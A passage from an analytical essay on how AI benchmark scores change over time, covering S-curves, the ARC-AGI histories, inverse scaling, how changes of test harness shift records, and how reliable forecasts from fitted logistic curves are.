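The end of the curve is missing because developers lose interest in a test that no longer shows off their models. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, 58% of the cells are empty. Models from before 2023 have no scores on tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench, which did not yet exist. Models from after 2024 often have none on HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, older tests of common sense and school science that developers no longer routinely report.

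Ott and colleagues also found that many language benchmarks had no new records, or no results at all, from 2019 onwards. Because the trajectories in their survey contain only records, a benchmark that reached its ceiling would show no plateau, however long it stayed there.

Akhtar and colleagues had trouble with current leaderboards, many of which are out of date and omit new models, and they had to leave out BIG-Bench for lack of usable data. Their saturation counts come from a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so the counts do not show how scores changed over time. The researchers recommend collecting scores continuously, partly to tell real saturation from a temporary pause.

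The recorded histories of FrontierMath Tier 4 and MATH include both ends of the S-curve. But the exact shape of the FrontierMath Tier 4 curve is uncertain because the benchmark changed version, and a single model accounts for most of the lower half of the climb on MATH.

Whether the S-curve is "typical" depends on how loosely the term is used. In the loosest sense, almost any hard test that models eventually master will produce one, because early enough models score at the floor and no later model can score above 100%. GPT-2 would have scored zero on FrontierMath in 2019, so the test's history could have a flat start of six years or more if such scores were recorded. Since the scale produces the flat parts at both ends, the more important question is whether scores move between them in one smooth rise.

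The evidence that recorded histories are S-shaped is thin but mildly favourable. The spread of question difficulty suggests that scores should rise in one smooth curve, and Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from a more flexible one. But the survey with by far the most histories found that bursts and stalls were common, though its data were too incomplete to show how many were real. It is reasonable to expect roughly an S from a new benchmark if scores start near the floor and it stays in use until models master it. Most recorded histories cover only part of that span, and a straight line describes many of them as well as the data allow.

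## Benchmarks whose progress took other shapes

A benchmark's history should be S-shaped if four assumptions hold: capability grows steadily, item difficulties form a single cluster, solving any item depends on the same underlying skill, and evaluators keep measuring in the same way. In Ott and colleagues' survey, 22% of histories stalled and then rose in a burst. The survey could not show which assumption had failed, though the records of individual benchmarks sometimes can.

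### A flat start and a jump on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019, is the best-known example of a benchmark where scores stayed near zero for years and then rose suddenly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, now runs the ARC-AGI benchmark. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and it scored 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

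The run with the higher score cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle and the run with the lower score $26, while people solved the puzzles for about $5 each. The estimates are rough because OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first put the expensive run at about $3,000 per puzzle and then, in spring 2025, at about $30,000. The $4,560 estimate dates from December 2025. The amount of computing is better documented. The preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the expensive run and six in the cheap one, using about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both.

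The jump looks different beside the scores of models that developers released. The table takes its 2024 scores from ARC Prize (2024), the released o3's score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) and Grok 4's from The Decoder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores from December 2025 to February 2026, and the last score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

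| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview (not released) | 75.7% or 87.5% | $26 or $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 53% | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 68% | $1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $12 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7 |
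| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | |

Without the o3 preview, ARC-AGI scores follow an ordinary S-curve. A logistic curve drawn through o1-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro passes within about 5 points of every other released model in the table. Its rate is 3.0 per year, close to the 2.9 given by multiplying ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 by growth of 14 ECI points a year. Epoch AI estimated that slope partly from ARC-AGI scores, so the agreement is not independent evidence. On this curve, the best score in December 2024 would have been about 32%. The preview's cheaper run scored 44 points higher, a level the curve reaches seven or eight months later.

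Any explanation therefore has to cover both why general models' scores rose above the floor in 2024 and why one unreleased model scored so much higher than the rest.

#### New reasoning methods

New reasoning methods are the best explanation for the first. Four years of larger models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, added 5 points. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on a later benchmark, even the newest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning first. If size and data had been enough, those models should have scored well without reasoning.

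The arrival of reasoning models also violated the assumption of steady growth. Epoch AI's trend lines imply that reasoning models started nearly 5 ECI points ahead of other models. Given ARC-AGI's slope, a gain of that size would raise a score from 5% to about 12%. This can explain much of the difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview, but only a small part of the o3 preview's lead.

#### Training on the task

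OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not trained directly on the puzzles, though its training data probably included some of them from the web. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

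In the medium run, the released o3 returned no result for seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still 16 points below the preview's cheaper run. Training on the task may explain some of that gap, but the released o3 was also a different model, with less computing power and extra tuning for use in products.

Training may also have raised later scores. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and learn from the correct ones. The foundation believes that developers' training had covered the format, deliberately or not, because Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of bare numbers, referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is strong evidence of exposure,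 but it does not show how many points the exposure added.

#### More computing per question

Repeating the attempts many more times raised the o3 preview's score only modestly, from 75.7% to 87.5%. That adds 0.81 to the logit, or 0.36 for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, moving from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7% would take more than 100 billion times as much computing. ARC Prize similarly argued that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level.

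That argument goes too far, because extra computing helps much more when a system can check its attempts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the example grids. ARC Prize lists this system at 43%, against 5% for GPT-4o on its own. More computing therefore explains a good deal of the rise only when combined with a method that uses it.

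#### Reading the grids

Some researchers doubt that reasoning was the main obstacle on ARC-AGI. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (anokas) sorts the puzzles by size and finds that o3 did much worse on large grids, whereas people found large and small grids equally hard. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that take images as input often fail because they misread the grid. If so, the score depends on reading the grid as well as reasoning about it, and part of the rise came from models learning to keep track of long blocks of numbers.

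The flat start also hid some progress, because ARC-AGI gives no credit for a nearly correct grid. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) tested eight early language models and also recorded how often each produced a grid of the right size. This easier measure showed differences between models that solved almost no puzzles.

Scores appear to have reached the test's ceiling. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results between June and November 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored exactly 98.5%. Models limited by their own abilities would be unlikely to all get the same score, so the missing 1.5 points probably come from one or two faulty puzzles.

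### A plateau and a second climb

General-purpose models were not the first to make progress on ARC-AGI-1. In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest for programs built specially for the puzzles, and the winner solved about 20% of a private test set. It worked by brute force, trying out combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. When ARC Prize opened a new contest in June 2024, the record was 33%. By November it was 55.5%, and the o3 preview followed a month later. (Vahdati and colleagues put all scores before 2024 below 20%, which is hard to square with the contest organisers' own figures.)

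Across all kinds of systems, the best score rose to 20%, gained only 13 points over the next four years, and then climbed more than 50 points in six months. Reasoning models contributed most to the second climb but did not start it. The best contest entries of 2024 used test-time training, in which a language model trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering.

Scores plateaued below the benchmark's limit, and even below what brute force could reach. Between them, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, more than twice the winner's share. Some of the remaining 51% needed a different approach. ARC Prize observed in 2024 that systems that write a program for each puzzle tend to solve different kinds of puzzle from systems that predict the answer grid directly.

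Scores here seem to have risen in two stages because the puzzles don't test a single skill, though two clusters of difficulty can also produce this shape. A puzzle with a short solution in hand-written operations is easy for a search program, however hard it is for a language model. The order of difficulty therefore depends on the method, and each method can plateau at a different score. In April 2025, for instance, models that followed a single chain of reasoning clustered around 30%, while o3 scored 53%. Some forecasters use the same idea to model overall AI progress as one S-curve on top of another.

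Changes in effort might explain the plateau instead. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes, while the 2024 contest offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams. Some of the second climb would probably have come years earlier with that much money and attention. Contest entries and commercial models were also scored on different puzzles, and ARC Prize warns that the two sets may not be equally difficult.

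### A nearly straight rise on WeirdML

WeirdML is the clearest case of progress without a visible bend. In Epoch AI's acceleration study, a single straight line predicted its progress best. The line describes an index rather than the raw scores. Epoch AI built this index by fitting an item response model to individual attempts.

Steady gains on such an index still produce an S-shaped score history, but WeirdML's slope is so gentle that the S is hard to see. If the best model gained 8 ECI points a year, roughly the pace before April 2024, a slope of 0.08 would give scores of 22%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 78% in successive years around the midpoint. The yearly gains differ by less than 3 percentage points, which is too little to notice on a test with 17 tasks.

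The assumption of steady growth held up better on WeirdML than on the other measures because the difficulty of its tasks isn't tightly clustered. Scores on METR's task suite also rise gradually because its task lengths are spread fairly evenly.

The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence for a constant pace. Epoch AI judged each trend by how well it predicted later results. On WeirdML, the first forecast started from January 2025, when the data already included the first reasoning models, so a straight line fitted to that data could reflect part of any jump they had caused. The ECI forecasts began in June 2024, before those models existed, so a straight line did not have this advantage.

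### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tests, scores fall for a while as models get better. A frontier curve cannot show this fall because it plots only the best score so far. On that curve, a fall and recovery look like a long flat stretch followed by a late rise.

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021, was an early example of a benchmark on which larger models could score lower than smaller ones. It has 817 questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs. In one family of models, the largest was truthful 17% less often than a model 60 times smaller. The larger models had picked up more of the common misconceptions. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

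Scores recovered with later models, mostly because developers trained them differently. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives the model an accuracy of about 60% on the multiple-choice version. Before training on human feedback, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 at the same stage, so most of its lead came from that training rather than from greater size.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022, collected more tests of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues describe its 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, the model must judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, although the outcome suggests the opposite. The outcome agrees with the odds in every worked example in the prompt, so a model can easily learn to judge by the outcome instead.

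Many of the declines reversed as models grew. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim, Tay and Le, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks, using up to about five times as much training computation as the largest model in the contest. Scores fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose on one. GPT-4 later got nearly every question about the bets right.

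Two ordinary S-curves are enough to produce a U. Suppose that each question has two options and a misleading cue. A model notices the cue on a share d of the questions and guesses on the rest. On a share t of the questions where it notices the cue, it also understands why the cue is wrong. Its expected score is

s = (1 − d)/2 + dt

A weak model that never notices the cue scores 50%. A better one with d = 0.8 and t = 0.1 scores 18%, and a strong one with d = 1 and t = 0.95 scores 95%. Both d and t rise steadily with capability, but d rises first. The frontier curve for these three models is 50%, 50% and 95%, so it doesn't show the drop to 18%.

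The usual item curves assume that one skill decides the score and that more of it always helps. That assumption fails here because two skills are involved, and the chance of success on an item can fall as a model improves.

### Benchmarks still near the floor

A benchmark whose scores stay near zero is not yet an exception to any of the four assumptions. It may be in the slow start of an ordinary S-curve, or its pass mark may be too strict to show steady improvement.

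Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are a recent example of a strict pass mark. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The frontier curve for the number of tasks done to that standard was therefore at zero in November 2026. But when graders gave partial marks against the same standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. As with exact-match scoring, a long flat start followed by a sudden rise would be unsurprising even if the work improved at a constant rate.

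The two models also have roughly equal ECI scores, so the 17-point gap must come from something other than general capability. This makes it harder to predict from the ECI when a model will first meet the standard.

*ProgramBench* had a similar record in May 2026, when the best model had fully solved one of its 200 tasks but nearly solved 27. Such low scores can go out of date quickly, as they did that year on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models play simple grid-based games without being told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models in May. By November the record was above 80% under the same basic setup, and 100% under a more generous one.

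### Breaks caused by changed measurement

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a change in measurement can shift a frontier curve. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so it depends heavily on the model's memory of earlier moves. The foundation's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

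OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company changed two settings. With the new settings, the model kept its reasoning between moves, and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to make comparisons between companies fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether that setup was equally fair to every company's models. In September 2026, ARC Prize began publishing a second score for each model, obtained with an adapter for the developer's own system. The table shows both scores. The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and the others come from ARC Prize.

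| Date | Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Each model's highest score, with any harness, puts the benchmark's rise from 30% to almost 100% within 40 days. With the standard harness throughout, the first score above 20% and the first above 80% are 108 days apart. Mixing harnesses makes the rise look nearly three times as fast and puts the end of the curve in September, when the standard score still had more than a third of the way to go. Even with the standard harness, scores rose faster than on FrontierMath Tier 4, so most of the speed was real. According to The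 Decoder, ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning.

The adapter helped some models much more than others, adding 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 for Fable 5.2. It also made thinking time matter less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across effort settings, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

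Smaller changes can matter when scores are near zero. Claude Opus 4.8 more than tripled the record, to 1.5%, with a new default prompt that explicitly invited the model to pass notes to itself from one move to the next. The prompt may explain some of the increase. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000.

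The choice of test set can also change the curve. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 reached 100% on the public demonstration games on 29 July 2026. The official record on the private games was then about 30%. Developers can study the public games in advance, so the two results belong on separate curves.

Added software also raised scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the original format. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) checked a system from the company Poetiq that has a model revise its answers repeatedly. The system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The ARC Prize Foundation lists such systems separately, so an analyst can leave them out of a history of models.

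A new version of a test can make the best models appear to get worse. In April 2025, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, so a single curve for "ARC-AGI" that switched to the newer puzzles would have dropped by about 50 points. A changed prompt or a revised answer key is easier to overlook than a new numbered version, because the benchmark keeps its name.

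## Extrapolating a fitted curve

Extending a curve fitted to past scores beyond the last data point gives a forecast. The forecast's reliability depends mainly on how much of the S the scores already cover, and on whether the ceiling is estimated from those scores or from outside evidence.

### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose the best score on a test was 2% in year 0 and 12% in year 2, and the floor is zero. For any ceiling above 12%, exactly one logistic curve passes through both scores. The table shows three of these curves.

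| Year | Ceiling 40% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | 31% | 39% | 48% |
| 5 | 36% | 50% | 70% |
| 6 | 39% | 56% | 86% |

In year 3 the curves are only 4 points apart, although the lowest has passed its midpoint. On a test with 198 questions, a score of 24% has a standard error of 3 points, so a forecaster could not reliably tell which curve the models were following. By year 6 the highest and lowest curves are 47 points apart.

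The logistic formula shows where the information about the ceiling is. With a floor of zero, the score s grows at a relative rate of

(1/s) × ds/dt = k(1 − s/L)

The ceiling L affects this rate only through the term s/L. At a score of 5%, the rate is 5% below its starting value if the ceiling is 100%, and 12.5% below if the ceiling is 40%. Estimating the ceiling from early scores means measuring that small drop and extrapolating to the score at which the rate would reach zero.

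Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the error in estimated ceilings using about 35,000 fits to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error was below 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95%. On a benchmark with a true ceiling of 95%, an error of up to 20% would put the estimate anywhere from 76% to 114%. Two audits of SWE-bench Verified conflict, but together they still give a much narrower range for its ceiling, from 84% to 95%.

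Fitting programs also generally put the ceiling too low, and noisier data make this worse, according to Modis, who had made more than 15,000 logistic fits by 2007. On benchmarks, this error is more likely because forecasters normally rule out ceilings above 100%. If the true ceiling is 95%, a fit can be at most 5 points too high but could be 50 points too low.

To avoid setting the ceiling too low, Modis fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18% too low ten years later, though that was within the expected error in Modis's own tables.

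### The same problem in epidemics

Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty in predicting the peak of an outbreak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection under lockdown to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past data well, but parameter values that fitted almost equally well produced either a peak or continued exponential growth. The fit gave only a 26% chance of a peak, but active cases did peak around 18 April.

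Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, just after the data ended, which may have changed the outcome. But neither the new rules nor poor records explain all of the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with perfect records and a lockdown too weak to stop it. A fit to its growth phase still produced a wide range of forecasts and gave the lockdown a 3% chance of succeeding. Adding more data did not always narrow the range.

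They also warn that a bend in the curve does not prove that a peak is coming, because growth can slow for a while and then continue exponentially at a lower rate.

Benchmark forecasters have an advantage over the epidemiologists, because a score cannot pass 100% and an audit can often locate the ceiling more exactly. They lose that advantage when forecasting AI capability in general, where they have no such limit to work with.

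### A plateau below 80%

A set of fits from 2025 shows how a low ceiling can mislead. In an online discussion, an analyst reported fitting logistic and cumulative normal curves to the percentage scores on four leaderboards, apparently including SWE-bench Verified. The analyst wanted to find out how many tasks were impossible, and assumed that scores would level off once all the solvable tasks had been solved. All the curves levelled off below 80%.

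The analyst did not believe the result because it implied that more than 20% of the tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified. The analyst thought it more likely that progress was slowing and that the slowdown had lowered the fitted ceilings.

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That narrowly exceeded the supposed plateau, but a model that had memorised some solutions could pass a few tasks that were otherwise impossible. The audits are better evidence against the fitted ceiling. Even OpenAI's harsher audit, published in 2026, found serious faults in only 16% of the tasks.

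The slowdown explanation is harder to judge because scores could bend early due to slower progress, a tail of hard tasks, or the low-ceiling bias that Modis describes. To detect a real slowdown, the analyst proposed fitting a symmetric normal curve to the first part of a benchmark's history and checking whether later scores fall behind it. Scores should follow that curve if task lengths are lognormal and models improve steadily. The analyst recognised that one benchmark would give only a weak signal, and that it would take several to measure the pace of progress usefully. Faulty tasks would also have to be removed first, since they too slow the end of the curve.

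### Back-tests against training compute

To back-test a curve, researchers fit it to the earlier scores and compare its forecast with the later ones. Epoch AI's 2023 study did this for language models of 36 sizes, using training compute instead of dates. For overall scores on collections of tasks such as BIG-Bench Hard, S-curves extended over a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew as the curves were extended further.

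Single tasks were much less predictable. Epoch AI's David Owen reported an average error of 18 points for them in his 2024 paper on this work. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, so a minority with very large errors must have raised the average. Some of these errors cancel out when many tasks are combined, which is a reason to trust a forecast for a broad benchmark more than one for a narrow test.

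To put a date on a forecast based on compute, one must also predict how fast compute will grow. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, compute for the top-scoring models grew tenfold about every eight months. The same 6-point error could therefore apply to a forecast for next year or for the year after next, depending on how fast compute grows.

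Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the models from one period, and on four of six benchmarks the curves still held in the next. However, they compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, and most of the periods lasted three months. The results support using a fitted curve for another few months, but not extending it to much larger models. Their method can also show when a curve needs refitting. If more new models than expected score above it, training methods have probably changed.

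### Back-tests against release dates

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then repeatedly fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one.

Two of the methods fit an S-curve directly to release date or training compute. The other four first extrapolate general capability along a straight line, then use an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. They measure capability by either a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

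| Forecast made from | Directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

These are root-mean-square errors for frontier models. With release dates, both two-step methods have lower errors than the direct S-curve, probably because they can use all the models to estimate how capability relates to score, while the direct method can use only the few record-setters. They also extend a straight line into the future, so the benchmark's ceiling does not distort the estimated pace of progress.

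The differences between methods are uncertain because each group contained few frontier models. Some test periods were as short as two months, so an error of 8 or 12 points may be typical only of short forecasts.

#### Forecasts for January 2026

In a paper dated March 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The record that month was 80.9%, set by Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was 6 points too high. A forecast of no progress from the spring 2025 record of about 64% would have been 17 points too low.

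The team had expected their forecasts to be too low, if anything, because most of their data came from before reasoning models. But their assumption that a perfect model could score 100% probably raised them. If 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, a model that solved 87% of the sound ones would score only 78% to 83%. That range includes the actual record, but it is not a full correction, because a lower ceiling would also have made the fitted curve steeper and so raised the forecast for the sound tasks.

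They also predicted 54% for models using their own simple tools. That figure can't be tested against publicly reported scores, because those came from systems with more elaborate tools. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, the single forecast was 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert.

Their dates for reaching a given score have wide, lopsided ranges. They expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, the interval for matching the expert ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The late side is longer because a slightly slower pace or flatter curve delays the date by much more than a slightly faster pace or steeper curve brings it forward.

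#### Other forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. In August, tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% by the end of that month, while the record was about 75%. The record had been about 64% when the scenario was published, so the actual gain was roughly half the predicted one.

Epoch AI's 2026 study of acceleration tested forecasts of general capability, rather than single benchmarks, up to 12 months ahead. It found that progress sped up on three of its four measures, so extending a single line from the earlier years would have underestimated later progress on those three. None of the trends it compared approaches a ceiling, so the study did not test how well an S-curve would have predicted progress.

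#### Early scores and middle scores on ARC-AGI-1

The scores of released models on ARC-AGI-1 provide a simple check of how much the starting point matters. The table extends two logistic curves, each with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. The first passes through GPT-4o's 5% from May 2024 and o1-preview's 18% from September 2024. The second passes through o1-preview's score and o3's 53% from April 2025.

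| Date | Actual score | Forecast from 5% and 18% | Forecast from 18% and 53% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 53% | 73% | |
| July 2025 | 68% | 89% | 69% |
| December 2025 | 90.5% | 98% | 88% |
| February 2026 | 96% | 99% | 92% |

The later pair gives forecasts within 4 points of the actual scores for ten months. The earlier pair gives forecasts about 20 points too high in both April and July. At low scores, a few points change the estimated rate a lot. The first reasoning models had also just appeared, so part of the rise from 5% to 18% was a one-off jump, and fitting the curve to it projected that jump forward as a lasting pace.

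A curve fitted to scores from the middle of the S can still predict later scores poorly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, 40% of the problems were faulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 21% of the sound problems in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 52% in December. A logistic curve through those two points predicts about 90% for March 2026, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 63% that month. The two record scores were only two months apart, so the improvement from a single release determined the whole slope. Scores from the middle of the curve are most useful for extrapolation when they span several releases.

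### A limit on the score or a limit on the models

In 2026, several writers argued over whether S-shaped score histories show that AI progress is slowing. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the maximum score on a test with a limit on what models can do. A percentage score has a maximum because the test has a fixed number of questions, so reaching 100% on one test doesn't show where the limit of the technology is, if it has one.

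*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, examines four charts that the management professor Ethan Mollick used as evidence of exponential progress. On GPQA Diamond, scores ran from about 12% to 94%, and the eight latest models all scored below the exponential curve. On GDPval, a test of professional work, the exponential curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April. The essay concludes that the charts show improvement slowing along a logistic curve.

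An exponential cannot describe a percentage score for long, because the score cannot exceed 100%. Even when capability grows steadily, a score flattens near its ceiling, so the flattening alone does not mean that models are improving more slowly. For example, the record on GPQA Diamond was already about 93% in December 2025 and had little room to rise. Over the next nine months, the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 31% to 98%, partly because the test was revised, and the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 155 to 166.

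A score as high as 93% could not have shown a change in the pace of progress. With 198 questions, its standard error is nearly 2 points, so one standard error either side covers roughly 91% to 95%. The logit rises by 0.6 over that range, as much as it does between 50% and 65%.

The essay reported no sign of acceleration in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. No model on its chart had reached 40%, and the newest one was below the exponential curve. By April the record was about 50%, above the curve's value of roughly 45% for that date. The curve was due to reach 100% in early 2027. The apparent slowdown did not last, but the new score may have come from a different setup, so it does not show that growth was exponential.

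#### An S-curve for a measure without a maximum

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon partly to avoid this problem. Benchmarks were saturating ever faster, while the length of task that a model can complete has no built-in maximum. So when Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, they were making a claim about the technology, not just about a test. ICML lists their 2026 paper as a position paper.

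The fitted curve was steepest in June 2025, which implies a ceiling of twice its height at that date. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes in July. If the curve passed between those two values in early June, at about 1 hour 43 minutes, it would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

The data behind the fitted curve ended with a model released in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, had a horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee. Scott Alexander likewise points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released after the analysis fell far from the predicted curve.

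The size of the error is uncertain because horizon estimates for the newest models depend heavily on METR's assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternative fits reduce recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%, which could bring five hours down to a little over three. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's standard estimates, so the five-hour figure is the fairer comparison.

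#### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning added to it:

horizon = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is the base model's capability at date t and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for reasoning models. Both follow logistic curves, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base capability rose fastest in November 2024 and reasoning quality in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then began to level off.

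The product is meant to let one technology take over as another slows down. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each part passes its midpoint, and finally plateaus. A product's percentage growth rate is the sum of its parts' rates, and a logistic curve's rate always falls, so the product's growth rate can never rise. Yet Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizon sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fitted version can allow for this in two ways. It switches the reasoning part on partway through, and it adds that part to a constant 1, so reasoning contributes little to the growth rate at first and more as it improves.

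Later results allow a rough test of the levelling-off. After June 2026, the reasoning curve had at most half its height left to climb, so the factor containing it could at most double. The base curve was well past its midpoint, so it had less than a doubling left. Under this fit, the horizon could therefore never reach four times its June 2026 value.

The best model's ECI rose from about 162 in June to 174 in November. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, which would mean the horizon grew a little over fivefold in five months. If a doubling takes 6 points instead, it grew fourfold, still above the limit. This is evidence against the forecast plateau, but it relies on an approximate conversion and on one unusually strong model.

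It also relies on the capability scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the intervals on the ECI depend on modelling assumptions, and suggests that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could be a shared measurement artefact. If so, their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it looks.

Ge and colleagues present their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Their claim is difficult to refute because it makes an exception for another breakthrough as large as reasoning. If progress continues, a supporter can say that such a breakthrough must have happened. To make the claim testable, they would have to define in advance what counts as one.

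#### An eventual limit does not date the slowdown

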